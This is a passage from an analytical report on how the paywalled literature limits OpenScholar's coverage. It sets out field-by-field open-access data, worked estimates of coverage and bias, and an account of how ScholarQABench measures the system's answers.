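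The greater danger is that the open paper misdescribes the original. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter reporting that, of 11,882 hospital patients given at least one narcotic, only four had become addicted. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) traced 608 later papers that cited the letter. Of these, 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 81% didn't mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital, although doctors were by then prescribing opioids for months of use at home.

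The letter has no abstract, so peS2o's filters would exclude it even if it were free to read. OpenScholar's information about it would most likely come from papers that cite it, and most of those leave out the fact that limits what it proves. To catch this kind of error, a reader has to open the cited passage and check whether it reports the paper's own result or one from another paper. If the result is from another paper, the reader needs to read the original, which may require a library subscription.

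## How much of each field the collection covers

OpenScholar probably covers mathematics, biology, physics and medicine best, and law, history and the arts worst. The most detailed evidence is a January 2023 count of Semantic Scholar's papers by field. The count is old and understates how open every field is, so combining it with newer open-access rates should give a better estimate for a particular field.

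### Papers and full texts by field

*The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* gives the number of paper records in Semantic Scholar and the number of papers with full text in S2ORC for each of 23 fields. The share in the table is the second number divided by the first. These full texts had not yet gone through peS2o's filters, which removed about a quarter of them. The last column uses Kandpal and colleagues' count of the openly licensed papers in version 3 of peS2o, which ends in October 2024.

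| Field | All records, 2023 | Full texts, 2023 | Share with full text | Openly licensed full texts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.7 million | 580,000 | 15.7% | 136,000 |
| Biology | 20.4 million | 2.2 million | 10.8% | 1.53 million |
| Physics | 11.6 million | 1.2 million | 10.3% | 415,000 |
| Medicine | 31.8 million | 2.9 million | 9.1% | 2.46 million |
| Psychology | 6.2 million | 540,000 | 8.7% | 367,000 |
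| Computer science | 9.7 million | 810,000 | 8.4% | 465,000 |
| Environmental science | 7.0 million | 400,000 | 5.7% | 1.00 million |
| Chemistry | 9.1 million | 430,000 | 4.7% | 409,000 |
| Engineering | 10.2 million | 390,000 | 3.8% | 661,000 |
| Economics | 6.2 million | 210,000 | 3.4% | 187,000 |
| Law | 1.1 million | 20,000 | 1.8% | 31,000 |
| History | 3.4 million | 40,000 | 1.2% | 37,000 |

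The figure of less than 5% for chemistry doesn't measure how much of current chemistry is open access, because the records include books, very old articles, works in other languages and duplicates that Semantic Scholar has failed to merge. Many are little more than a title. When Lo and colleagues built the first S2ORC, they discarded 80 million records that each had fewer than 100 characters of abstract and body text, though some of those were real papers that a reviewer might want.

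The field labels add more uncertainty, because Semantic Scholar had 60 million records with no field and puts some papers in several. The shares are therefore more useful for ranking fields than as percentages, and small differences between neighbouring rows are probably meaningless.

### Why mathematics shrinks under an open licence

Mathematics has the highest share of full texts, but accepting only openly licensed papers cuts their number by more than three quarters, from 580,000 to 136,000, even though the second count is 21 months newer. The same restriction cuts the number in physics by about two thirds and in computer science by over 40%.

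These fields rely most on arXiv, where few papers have an open licence. Kandpal and colleagues found 321,336 openly licensed papers among arXiv's more than 2.4 million, or about 13%. Most of the rest carry arXiv's own standard licence, which lets arXiv distribute the paper but gives readers no right to reuse it. Biomedical papers more often become free through journals that publish under CC BY, so the collection keeps most of the full texts in medicine.

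Some fields appear to grow, especially engineering and environmental science. Part of that growth is real, but the two counts also differ in how they assign papers to fields. The 2023 full-text counts add up to about 11.4 million, almost exactly the number of papers. The later counts add up to 9.3 million for only 6.3 million papers, so each paper appears in about one and a half fields on average. This double counting would raise the figure for mathematics too, so the counts may understate how much it fell.

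OpenScholar doesn't require an open licence for its full texts, so it probably keeps most of the arXiv papers. It therefore likely covers much more mathematics than a tool that uses only openly licensed text.

### The newest open-access rates

Published open-access rates for the same field can differ by 30 points or more, mainly because they count different publications.

In *Snapshot 2024*, Herb (2025) used OpenAlex to count articles, reviews, books and book chapters published worldwide in 2024. The open-access share was 52% in the life sciences, 49% in the health sciences, 41% in the social sciences (which in OpenAlex include the humanities) and 38% in the physical sciences. The physical sciences figure is an average across fields with very different rates, including mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science. Herb collected the data in May 2025, and the rates have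 probably risen since, because some publishers and repositories release papers only after a delay.

The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research publishes finer detail in *Le Baromètre français de la Science Ouverte 2024* (2025), which covers about 160,000 publications from 2023 that had a DOI and at least one author at a French institution. The ministry checked their open-access status in December 2024. A paper can be free both in a repository and from its publisher, so the last two columns overlap.

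| Discipline | Open by any route | Free in a repository | Free from the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80% | 67% | 42% |
| Chemistry | 78% | 64% | 53% |
| Physics and astronomy | 77% | 61% | 53% |
| Basic biology | 77% | 61% | 63% |
| Earth science and ecology | 71% | 53% | 58% |
| Computer science | 65% | 52% | 31% |
| Engineering | 65% | 49% | 41% |
| Medical research | 60% | 37% | 54% |
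| Humanities | 60% | 26% | 51% |
| Social sciences | 52% | 26% | 41% |

The share of works with full text in Semantic Scholar is 13 times as high in mathematics as in history, but the open-access share of French publications is only a third higher in mathematics than in the humanities. So history's low full-text share is probably due more to its books, older articles and non-English work than to paywalls on new English articles.

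The next French edition, *Le Baromètre français de la Science Ouverte 2025* (2026), gives an overall rate of 62%, down from 67% in the table's edition. The ministry doesn't treat this as a real fall. Unpaywall, the software that looks for free copies and supplies the access data, changed its methods, which lowered the rate for every year back to 2013. A five-point difference between two reports can therefore come entirely from a change in method.

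French research is also far more open than research worldwide. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, in *Open-Access Publishing in a Global Context* (2025), counted science and engineering articles and conference papers from 2022 in Scopus, Elsevier's citation database. Paywalled papers made up 69% of India's output, 48% of the United States' and 29% of the combined output of the European Union and United Kingdom. China's share stayed between 51% and 56% from 2012 to 2022. These differences help explain why the physical sciences look so closed worldwide. *Open access insights on disciplinary and global growth*, a market analysis by Elsevier, finds that subscription publishing remains strong in the physical sciences and engineering, particularly in China and India. For a chemistry question that draws mainly on Chinese and Indian work, the open share of the literature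 could be less than half what the French table suggests.

For journal articles alone, the gap between the sciences and the humanities has almost closed. *Open Access Uptake by Discipline*, from STM, the main trade association of academic publishers, also uses Scopus and counts articles, reviews and conference papers. In 2025, authors could pay or otherwise arrange for immediate open access for about 84% of papers, both in science, technology and medicine and in the social sciences and humanities. They did so for 52% of those papers in the first group and 54% in the second, so roughly 44% and 45% of all papers were open, before counting repository copies. But the count leaves out books, and it doesn't separate history or law from the much larger social sciences.

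Some publishers report their own open-access rates. Springer Nature's *2025 Open Access Report* gives a rate of 53% for its primary research, which excludes reviews and magazine content in Nature Portfolio journals. The Leiden Ranking, which has an edition that uses OpenAlex, reports rates for individual universities. The CWTS Leiden Ranking's *Indicators* (2025) explains that the ranking counts gold, hybrid, bronze and green papers as open and gives every university full credit for a shared paper. The ranking's core set contains only English-language papers in international journals and excludes many arts and humanities journals, so the core figures are a poor guide to coverage in history.

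The best rate for a reader's own field is the one measured on publications that most resemble the relevant literature in country, date and document type. A worldwide rate for the right kind of article is often a better guide than a national rate for the right discipline.

### Why fields differ

The oldest cause of the differences between fields is the habit of posting preprints. Physicists and mathematicians have shared papers on arXiv since the early 1990s, before most journals had websites. In astrophysics, *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) found that 80.5% of the papers it sampled were open, and the rate was between 78% and 82% in every subfield. A journal's access policy matters much less when the whole field posts preprints.

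In biomedicine, funders did more to make papers open access. The US National Institutes of Health has required the researchers it funds to deposit their papers in PubMed Central since 2008, at first within 12 months of publication and, since July 2025, immediately. Plan S, the policy of a mainly European group of funders, has required immediate open access since 2021. *Funders' open access mandates* (Céspedes, Hare and colleagues, 2026) compared 28.8 million papers from 2009 onwards and found that those backed by 36 selected funders were more often open access than those backed by other funders in every domain except the arts and humanities. The comparison can't prove that the mandates caused the difference, because well-funded researchers can also pay publication fees more easily.

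Those fees are a third cause. Many journals charge authors to make an article free, and US federal agencies let researchers pay these charges from grants, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A legal scholar or historian with no grant has to find the money elsewhere or use a route that charges no fee. In 2015 authors had the option of immediate open access for 39% of publications in the social sciences and humanities, compared with 67% in science, technology and medicine. Universities increasingly sign agreements that cover both subscriptions and authors' fees, and STM credits the spread of these agreements with widening open access in the social sciences.

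In chemistry, scholarly societies publish many of the leading journals and have long relied on subscriptions. The American Chemical Society is moving towards open access. ACS Publications' *Growing Open Access in Chemistry* (2026) reports 22,932 open articles in 2025, up from 15,879 in 2023. Without the total number of articles, these figures show growth but not the share of articles that are open.

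A paper in a subscription journal can also be free in a repository. Céspedes and colleagues cite earlier research showing that publishers' policies would allow authors to put over 80% of research in repositories. In France, 64% of chemists' 2023 papers had free repository copies. So many of the world's paywalled chemistry papers are probably unavailable to OpenScholar only because no author uploaded a copy.

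### Differences within a field

The age of the literature can matter as much as the field. In the National Center's data, 58% of papers from 2003 were paywalled, compared with 45% from 2022, but the center couldn't determine the status of about a quarter of the 2003 papers. Among papers with a known status, the paywalled share fell from 77% to 48%. OpenScholar will therefore find far more open text for a question about a recent gene-editing method than for one about a drug whose main trials date from the 1990s. peS2o's date filter removes even free papers from before 1970.

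Clinical research is less open than basic biology. In France, the open-access rates were 60% for clinical research and 77% for basic biology, mostly because clinicians deposit much less of their work in repositories. Some clinical results never become papers. Of the trials completed in 2022 and run at least partly in France, 51% had shared their results by 2025, and 23% had done so only in a public trial registry. The registry-only share was 48% for trials with industrial sponsors. A reviewer who checks only papers, paywalled or open, will miss these results.

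Regional journals are often open access, but many publish in languages other than English, and peS2o excludes their full texts for that reason. According to the National Center, researchers in low-income countries published 62% of their 2022 papers in fully open journals, compared with 30% for researchers in high-income countries. Among papers backed by three Brazilian funders, Céspedes and colleagues found that 41–47% of those in journals owned by seven large publishers were open, compared with 70–71% of those in other journals.

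*The CWTS Leiden Ranking 2025* (Leiden Madtrics, 2025) reports that about a third of the University of São Paulo's publications appear outside the international core journals and almost a fifth are in Portuguese. OpenScholar would have, at best, an English abstract for most of the Portuguese papers.

Some journals are missing from the databases altogether. *Beyond openness* (2025) compared OpenAlex with Wanfang, a large Chinese database. OpenAlex had 31 of Wanfang's 44 Chinese biology journals and 162 of its 253 medical journals, but only 9 of 37 in history and geography and 7 of 37 in philosophy and religion. Semantic Scholar's coverage may differ, but any journal it lacks is also missing from its total number of records, so the shares in the first table don't account for these gaps.

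Articles are much more open than most other documents. At Cnam, a French public institution for higher and adult education, 71% of articles were open, compared with 41% of conference papers and 36% of book chapters, according to Cnam's *Baromètre de la science ouverte* (2026). This is only one institution, but the order is plausible. Theses are an exception. In France, 76% of theses from 2023 are free to read, with over 90% in mathematics and under 50% in law and literature. This helps OpenScholar little, because Lo and colleagues tried to remove dissertations from S2ORC. Kandpal and colleagues drew on a directory of over 94,000 open academic books for their training data, but had to collect the books separately from peS2o.

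### Two worked estimates

A reader can roughly estimate the collection's coverage of a field from the share of relevant works that are open, the share of those with full text in the datastore, and the share of the rest that have a public abstract.

full text = relevant works × share open × share of open works captured

abstract only = (relevant works − full text) × share with an abstract

The capture share is the hardest to find, but Kandpal and colleagues' figures allow a rough check in biomedicine. They collected 4.07 million openly licensed articles directly from PubMed Central. peS2o had 2.46 million openly licensed papers in medicine and 1.53 million in biology, with an unknown overlap, so it had between 2.5 and 4.0 million in the two fields together. That is 60% to 98% of the PubMed Central number. 75% is a reasonable middle value, but only a rough one, because the two sets don't match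 exactly.

Suppose first that a biomedical question, such as how gut bacteria affect a patient's response to cancer immunotherapy, has 100 relevant papers, all English research articles published between 2015 and September 2024. About 50% of health and life sciences papers are open access worldwide, while in France the share is 60% for medical research and 77% for basic biology. If 60% of the relevant papers are open access and OpenScholar has the full text of 75% of those, it would have 45 papers in full (100 × 0.60 × 0.75). PubMed shows most biomedical abstracts, so we can assume that 95% of the other 55 papers have one, which leaves 52 with only an abstract and 3 with neither.

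The second question is how the railways changed farming villages in nineteenth-century France. Suppose again that there are 100 relevant works, this time 35 books, 20 book chapters, 25 articles in French and 20 in English, with five of the English articles dating from before 1970. This mix is invented, but historians will recognise the importance of books. If a third of the 15 later English articles are open and the capture share is again 75%, about four are available in full. Assume that about half of the other later English articles, about half of the French articles and three of the book chapters have an English abstract.

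| Works | Number | Full text | Abstract only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Immunotherapy: all articles** | **100** | **45** | **52** | **3** |
| Railways: English articles since 1970 | 15 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Railways: older English articles | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Railways: French articles | 25 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| Railways: book chapters | 20 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Railways: books | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| **Railways: all works** | **100** | **4** | **21** | **75** |

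The immunotherapy estimate is fairly sensitive to the open share. At 50% open, the number of full texts falls to about 38, and at 77% it rises to about 58. The abstract column also overstates the datastore's coverage, because it includes abstracts that only a live search could supply. The datastore has about a third as many abstracts as Semantic Scholar. If that ratio held here, the datastore would contain only 17 of the 52 abstracts, although recent English papers should be better covered than average. The estimate also leaves out papers published since October 2024, and there may be many in a field as active as immunotherapy.

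The history estimate depends much less on paywalls. Even if all 15 of the later English articles were open, the number of full texts would rise only from 4 to about 11, because books, chapters and articles in French make up 80 of the 100 works.

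## When missing papers change a review's findings

Missing papers bias a review's conclusion only if their results differ from those of the papers it includes. A review can miss nearly half the relevant studies and still estimate the average effect correctly, though less precisely. Comparisons of open and paywalled papers have found differences in some fields, but not in a consistent direction. Missing papers are most likely to affect conclusions that a single paper could overturn, such as a claim that a drug has no serious side effects.

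### Precision and bias

Leaving papers out shortens a review's list of papers, which matters most in a systematic review, where the list is part of the result. It also makes any estimate less precise, because chance has more influence on a smaller set of studies. Finally, it may bias the conclusion, moving it in a particular direction away from what the full set of papers would show.

For a simple average, the bias is:

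bias = share of studies missing × (average of open studies − average of missing studies)

If a share m of the papers is missing, and the open papers average O and the missing ones average P, then the average across all papers is (1 − m)O + mP. The open average minus the full average is therefore m(O − P).

Suppose 40 equally precise studies have measured how much a tutoring programme raises test scores, in standard deviations. The 22 open studies have an average effect of 0.30, and the 18 paywalled ones have an average of 0.18. The average of all 40 is 0.246, or (22 × 0.30 + 18 × 0.18) ÷ 40. A review that used only the open studies would report 0.30, which is 0.054 too high. This error equals the share of studies that are missing (0.45) multiplied by the difference between the two averages (0.12).

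The open-only average is also less precise. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to move it, is about 1.35 times as large as with all 40 studies (√(40 ÷ 22)). The table assumes each study has a standard error of 0.20 and includes a case where the paywalled studies have the same average as the open ones.

| Studies in the average | Average effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
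|---|---|---|---|
| All 40, if the paywalled average is 0.18 | 0.246 | 0.032 | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| All 40, if the paywalled average is 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.032 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| The 22 open studies, in either case | 0.300 | 0.043 | 0.22 to 0.38 |

If the two groups have the same average, losing 45% of the studies widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. But a reader who has only the open studies sees the last row either way, and can't tell from it whether 0.30 is right or too high.

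A larger literature would make the open-only average more precise but would not reduce its bias. With 4,000 studies in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about 0.004, but the bias would still be 0.054.

The same arithmetic shows how different the missing studies would have to be to matter. For the tutoring programme to have no effect on average, the paywalled studies would need to average about −0.37, meaning that tutoring does real harm, which is unlikely. But if a school needs an effect of at least 0.20 to justify the cost, a paywalled average below 0.08 would change the decision. A reader can roughly estimate the paywalled average from public abstracts, which usually give the main result but sometimes make it sound better than it is.

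Real studies differ in size, and a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of several studies, gives more weight to the more precise ones. The formula still works if m is the missing share of the total weight. *Grey literature in systematic reviews* gives an example from research on vitamin C and the common cold, where leaving out the unpublished studies removed 2 of 29 studies but only 0.5% of the participants, and the estimated risk ratio stayed at 0.95.

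*Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* shows how much available and missing studies can differ. It compared the journal literature with US Food and Drug Administration records and found an average effect of 0.47 in published trials and 0.23 in unpublished ones. If one trial in six were missing, that difference would make a simple average 0.04 too high. But the unpublished trials involved only two of the eight drugs, so a review of either of those two would probably have a much larger error than a review of the whole class.

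OpenScholar writes prose and doesn't calculate averages, but the formula also applies to statements such as "most studies find a benefit". If 80% of the open studies and 50% of the paywalled ones found a benefit, and 45% of all the studies were paywalled, a review of only the open studies would overstate the share that found a benefit by 13.5 percentage points. The missing share also depends on the question, because a paywalled trial's public abstract may report the main result but not the side effects.

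### Do open and paywalled papers differ?

Research on psychotherapy for depression shows one of the clearer differences. Léonard and Tirelli (2023), in *Comparing Methodological Quality*, compared 199 effect sizes from open articles with 268 from paywalled ones and found that the open articles reported smaller effects. The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen paywalled result would be larger than a randomly chosen open one about 61% of the time. The open articles also had larger samples; the open one would have the larger sample in about 66% of such pairs.

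These two differences may be connected, since small trials tend to produce more extreme results and journals may favor the striking ones. A review of the open articles alone would make therapy look less effective than the full literature does. It might also be closer to the truth, because it would rest on larger trials. The formula measures distance from the full literature, which has its own biases.

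Research on athletes who train in low-oxygen air shows a difference in the opposite direction. *Aerobic Intermittent Hypoxic Training Is Not Beneficial for Maximal Oxygen Uptake* found that open-access studies reported larger gains in peak power than other studies (p = 0.005), but found no statistically significant difference for oxygen uptake. The difference in power may have little to do with access, because access was closely tied to the country and decade of publication, and studies published after 2010 also reported larger gains in power.

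The evidence on quality is just as mixed. Léonard and Tirelli found that open articles were more likely to have a high risk of bias (flaws in design or conduct that could distort the result). They suggest this may be because paywalled articles report less about their methods, and the rating tool does not penalize unclear cases. They describe earlier comparisons as inconclusive, including *Quality Assessment of Studies Published in Open Access and Subscription Journals* (Pastorino, Milovanovic and colleagues, 2016), which compared cancer studies. *Systematic review and pooled analysis of randomized controlled trials*, which assessed 406 trials from the Gulf states, found no significant difference. Among trials from 2006 to 2018, 56% of the open ones and 57% of the others had a low risk of bias in how they generated their random sequence.

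Funding could matter more than quality, because a company that pays for a trial has an interest in the result. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* found that trials of online insomnia treatment were more often open access when they had possible sponsorship bias. It found no link between open access and insomnia scores, but that comparison used only 28 results and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

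Other evidence gives little reason to think that paywalls hide most industry trials. According to *Open access policies of leading medical journals*, companies fund about half of all medical research and have been slower than public funders to require open access, but they now commonly pay for it when a journal offers it. *Publication of clinical trials on medicinal products* followed up trials authorised in Hungary, 97% of which were started by companies. About 71% of the resulting publications were open access, and none of the factors it examined made open publication more likely.

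Differences in topic and place between open and paywalled papers probably skew a review's findings more than access itself does. Open-access rates vary widely between countries and fields, so the open papers on a question may cover a different mix of patients, schools or climates than all the papers on it. If a treatment works better in one country than another, a different mix of countries changes the average effect, even if every paper is equally sound.

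### The disputed citation advantage

Open papers may also be cited more than paywalled ones. This matters because OpenScholar retrieves and keeps papers partly by citation count.

Researchers have been arguing about this "open access citation advantage" since 2001. *Is the open access citation advantage real?* (Langham-Putrow, Bakker and Riegelman, 2021) searched 17 databases and found 134 studies that compared citations to open and other articles. Of these, 64 found an advantage, 37 found none, 32 found one only in part of their sample, and one was inconclusive. Only three studies had a low overall risk of bias. One found an advantage, one didn't, and one found it in a subset. The 134 studies were too different to pool. An earlier review that Langham-Putrow and colleagues cite gave a range from 5% fewer citations for open articles to 83% more.

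There are at least three explanations for a higher citation count:

- More people can read an open paper, so more people cite it.
- Authors often post a preprint before the journal version appears, which gives the paper longer to collect citations.
- Well-known authors may be more likely to make their work open, and authors in general may choose their best papers.

*The influence of funding on the Open Access citation advantage* (2022) reports that Kurtz and colleagues, who set out these explanations, thought early posting and selection were the main ones. It also describes two later studies that tried to remove the effect of authors' choices and still found citation advantages of 8% and 19%.

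Random assignment is the best way to rule out selection. In *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations* (2008), Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues randomly chose which of 1,619 articles in 11 physiology journals to make open and left the rest behind the paywall. The open articles had 89% more full-text downloads and 23% more unique visitors, but 24% fewer abstract downloads. Free access therefore increased reading, but a randomised study that Davis published in 2011 found no citation advantage. This may be because most researchers who write papers already have access through a university, and the additional readers rarely write papers.

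*Self-Selected or Mandated, Open Access Increases Citation Impact for Higher Quality Research* (2010) tested selection in another way. It compared papers that authors chose to make open with papers that their institutions required them to make open, and found an equally large citation advantage for both. It concludes that open access causes the additional citations, especially for the papers most worth citing. This argument is good if authors comply with the requirement for all their papers. If they comply mainly for their better ones, selection could still contribute to the advantage.

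*Does Open Access Foster Interdisciplinary Citation?* (2024) notes that early posting and selection may have a different influence now than in the 2000s, when researchers first proposed them as explanations.

OpenScholar's ranking uses the raw citation count, so an open paper benefits whether its extra citations come from free access, early posting or a famous author. An advantage of 8% to 19% would give a paper with 50 citations another 4 to 10. That could decide which of two closely ranked papers gets the last of the ten places, but age, subject and reputation usually affect citation counts far more. So the citation weighting probably does little harm to paywalled papers as a group.

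### "Full text on the net" bias

Concern that easily accessible papers crowd out the rest is older than most open-access policies. In a 2002 letter to *The Lancet*, Reinhard Wentz proposed the name "FUTON bias", for "full text on the net". He expected it to affect students and clinical staff with little search experience more than researchers used to comprehensive searches.

A group at the Mayo Clinic added "NAA bias", for "no abstract available". In *Does FUTON & NAA Bias Impact Visibility of Cardiology Research?*, Murali, Auethavekiat and colleagues used the phrase "picking the low-hanging fruit" for the tendency to rely on online full texts and ignore articles without abstracts. Murali, Murali and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of FUTON and NAA bias on visibility of research*, classified 324 journals in cardiology, kidney medicine, and rheumatology and immunology by what was available online,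 and compared their impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles). This kind of comparison can't easily show whether online availability raises impact factors, because the leading journals also had the most money to go online early.

"On the net" didn't necessarily mean free, and the original worry was about people's habits. A hurried doctor could still get the paper from a library. OpenScholar excludes the full text of paywalled papers by rule, so a more diligent user can't avoid the problem in the same way. Still, the two old biases match its treatment of the Leeds and Osaka trials fairly closely.

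Krieger, Richter and Austin (2008), in *An exploratory analysis of PubMed's free full-text limit on citation retrieval*, searched PubMed for four physical therapy questions with and without its free-full-text filter, and compared the articles' relevance and level of evidence. This design is easy to repeat, and the next step is to check whether the filter changes the answer to each question.

### How often results change when studies are missing

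Reviews can lose a large share of their sources without subscriptions. In *The proportion of articles behind paywalls*, Bobrowska, Davies and colleagues examined three medical reviews and measured how many of the articles needed after abstract screening were paywalled. The share was 24% (13 of 54) in a systematic review of inherited high cholesterol, 30% (46 of 151) in a review of drug repurposing for rare diseases, and 52% (72 of 139) in a rapid review of reproductive health. They did not test whether leaving those articles out would change the reviews' conclusions, but call for research on it.

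The best available guide is research that removed studies for other reasons. In *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019) recalculated 2,512 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews in medicine, after applying a shortcut. Each result was an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups of patients. The table gives four of the shortcuts, and its last two columns add up categories that Marshall and colleagues reported separately.

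| Shortcut | Studies kept | Result changed by less than 5% | Result changed by 5% or more | No usable data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only studies in PubMed | 89% | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Only the last 15 years | 64% | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| Only trials with at least 100 people | 52% | 46% | 29% | 25% |
| Only the last 10 years | 46% | 39% | 31% | 30% |

With the PubMed shortcut, statistical significance changed in 6.5% of the meta-analyses. Paywalls usually cause losses closer to those in the lower rows, where about half the studies are missing and most results either change noticeably or can't be calculated.

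Those rows probably overstate the effect of paywalls on a main result. A date limit can remove an entire topic, because all the trials on an old treatment may be more than ten years old. Paywalls are less likely to do that. If half of all studies were paywalled at random, a meta-analysis of four studies, the median in this sample, would have about a 6% chance of losing all of them (0.5⁴), and a meta-analysis of two would have a 25% chance. Readers could also find many of the missing main results in public abstracts.

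In another respect, the figures are optimistic. Marshall and colleagues assumed that a search would find every study the shortcut allowed, but OpenScholar passes only ten passages to its language model at a time.

Marshall and colleagues found no evidence that any shortcut biased results in a consistent direction. This is less reassuring for a single question than for medicine as a whole, because errors in opposite directions cancel out across thousands of topics. In environmental research, *Assessing the risk of bias in choice of search sources* (2020) found that the average effect differed significantly between studies listed in the usual databases and unlisted studies in 35% of meta-analyses. It also found that the average moved further as more studies went missing.

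Excluding unpublished or non-English work can also bias results, possibly in opposite directions. A study reported in Physician's Weekly found larger treatment effects in published trials than in unpublished ones, with odds ratios about 10% lower across 174 meta-analyses, so leaving out unpublished trials would tend to make treatments look better. It also found larger effects in non-English trials than in English ones, with odds ratios about 14% lower across 147 meta-analyses, so leaving out non-English trials would tend to make treatments look worse.

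The effect of unpublished studies on a particular review is hard to predict. *Grey literature in systematic reviews* removed them from eight meta-analyses relevant to children and recalculated the results. Four estimates barely changed and three changed a lot, though none of these changed in statistical significance. The eighth meta-analysis contained only unpublished studies, so it could not be recalculated.

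None of these exclusions closely resembles a paywall. Researchers and companies may leave a trial unpublished because it found no effect, so the result can determine whether the trial is missing. A paywalled paper has already passed peer review, and whether a paper is paywalled depends mostly on the journal, the funder and the author's habits. The difference in results between missing and available studies is therefore probably smaller for paywalled papers than for unpublished trials, but the number missing can be much larger. Since the bias is the product of the two, a smaller difference doesn't guarantee a smaller bias.

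### When a representative sample is enough

An overview of a subject doesn't need every paper. If the open papers cover the same range of methods, results and opinions as the paywalled ones, a good selection of open papers should lead to much the same overview.

Some evidence suggests that a review can miss papers and still reach similar findings. Marshall and colleagues cite a comparison of 16 pairs of rapid and full reviews on the same topics, in which most pairs gave similar results and two differed in important ways. They also cite an analysis of 200 meta-analyses, in which the most precise trial agreed with the pooled result on statistical significance 81% of the time.

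The argument depends on the open papers being representative, which varies by subject. It is fairly safe for a recent biomedical question with open work from many groups, but weak for a question about nineteenth-century French farming villages, where the main works are books. It also depends on what the reader will do with the answer. In a survey of 556 guideline developers and policymakers, also cited by Marshall and colleagues, the median respondent would accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer from a rapid review. Based on the 81% figure, relying on the best single trial would carry a risk of about 19%, nearly twice that limit.

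### The questions most exposed to missing papers

A representative sample is least useful when the answer depends on rare events or on one particular paper. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, and there are 40 studies of it with 100 patients each, 22 of them open access. The chance that none of the 4,000 patients has liver failure is about 2%. For the 2,200 patients in the open studies, it is about 11%. So even if every study reports its side effects fully, a review of only the open papers is about six times as likely to find no cases. In practice, the first warning may be a report of one patient in a specialist journal.

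One large trial can outweigh all the others combined. If nine open trials have 100 patients each and an average effect of 0.40, and one paywalled trial has 2,100 patients and an effect of 0.10, the average weighted by number of patients is 0.19. The paywalled trial is only one paper in ten but has 70% of the weight, so leaving it out more than doubles the average, to 0.40. If the trial is famous, OpenScholar will probably find its abstract or a description of it in an open paper. OpenScholar is more likely to miss it in the first months after publication, when few other papers have discussed it.

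One study is enough to disprove a claim that none exist. Even the PubMed shortcut, which kept 89% of the studies, left 3.7% of meta-analyses with none, and a searcher in those cases would have wrongly concluded that nobody had studied the question. If OpenScholar writes that no research has examined a topic, that shows at most that its searches didn't find any. A researcher should search elsewhere before repeating the claim in a grant application.

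A review can overstate consensus when different groups publish in different places. For instance, computer scientists may post preprints on using AI to read medical scans, while radiologists publish their tests of it in subscription journals. If the radiologists are more sceptical, the open papers will show more agreement than there is. Ten citations that agree may all come from one side of a dispute, so it helps to check which fields and research groups they represent.

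To establish who discovered or proposed something first, a review needs the earliest paper. If a random 45% of the papers on a subject were paywalled, the earliest would have a 45% chance of being among them, however many later ones were open. The actual risk is higher because older papers are less often free, and OpenScholar's datastore has nothing from before 1970. OpenScholar can easily present the earliest paper it has found as the first published, so a reader needs to trace the citations back to check.

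## What OpenScholar's own evaluation shows about completeness

OpenScholar's published tests don't measure what share of the relevant papers its answers include. In those tests, experts often judged its answers broader than answers other experts had spent about an hour writing, and OpenScholar-8B's citations supported its statements about as often as the experts' citations supported theirs. An answer can do well on both measures and still leave out much of the relevant literature.

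### The questions and who wrote them

To test the system, Asai and colleagues assembled ScholarQABench, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with scoring rules). Three of its seven parts reuse older datasets whose questions can each be answered from one paper. The other four are new, and their 2,967 questions generally require several papers.

| Part | Field | Questions | What experts supplied | What the team scored |
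|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Biomedicine | 208 | True or false | Answer, citations |
| PubMedQA | Biomedicine | 843 | Yes or no | Answer, citations |
| QASA | Computer science | 1,375 | Written answer | Answer, citations |
| ScholarQA-CS | Computer science | 100 | List of expected points | Points covered, citations |
| ScholarQA-Bio | Biomedicine | 1,451 | Question only | Citations |
| ScholarQA-Neuro | Neuroscience | 1,308 | Question only | Citations |
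| ScholarQA-Multi | Computer science, physics, biomedicine | 108 | Written answer with citations | Citations, quality of the answer, experts' preference |

There is no expert answer to compare with for 93% of the new questions. Six experts wrote the biomedicine and neuroscience questions by choosing a paper they knew and imagining what its authors might have wanted to find out beforehand. They also guessed whether an answer would need about 1, 10, 100 or more than 1,000 papers, but nobody searched for those papers.

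For each question in ScholarQA-CS, two experts listed the points a good answer should make. They searched for about 40 minutes without AI tools, then read answers from four AI services and could revise their lists. The average list has 4.4 points. One question asks which public datasets researchers use to test type inference in Python (software that works out what kind of data each variable holds). Only one of its five points covers the datasets themselves. The others are a definition, the importance of the subject, ways of measuring success and, as an optional extra, the main types of method.

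Experts wrote both the questions and the answers in ScholarQA-Multi. They had to ask about recent literature and could use ordinary search engines but no AI tools. Each answer took them 56 minutes on average, and over an hour for some physics topics.

### What the scores measure

On ScholarQA-CS, covering the expected points counts for 60% of the correctness score, with essential points worth twice as much as optional ones. The other 40% depends on length, expertise, citations and quoted excerpts. A language model marks the answers.

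A system can make the expected points without finding any papers. When Singh and colleagues reran this test for Scholar QA, Ai2's next system, they also tested models with no search at all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 61.5 on the expected points from memory, but only 58.0 when it wrote Scholar QA's answers using retrieved papers. OpenScholar-GPT-4o scored 49.3, barely more than the small Llama 3.1 model, which scored 48.8 from memory. Models can do well from memory partly because over 30% of the questions have expected points that call for background information, which a model can learn in training. Scholar QA beat all of these systems only on the total score, which also rewards citations.

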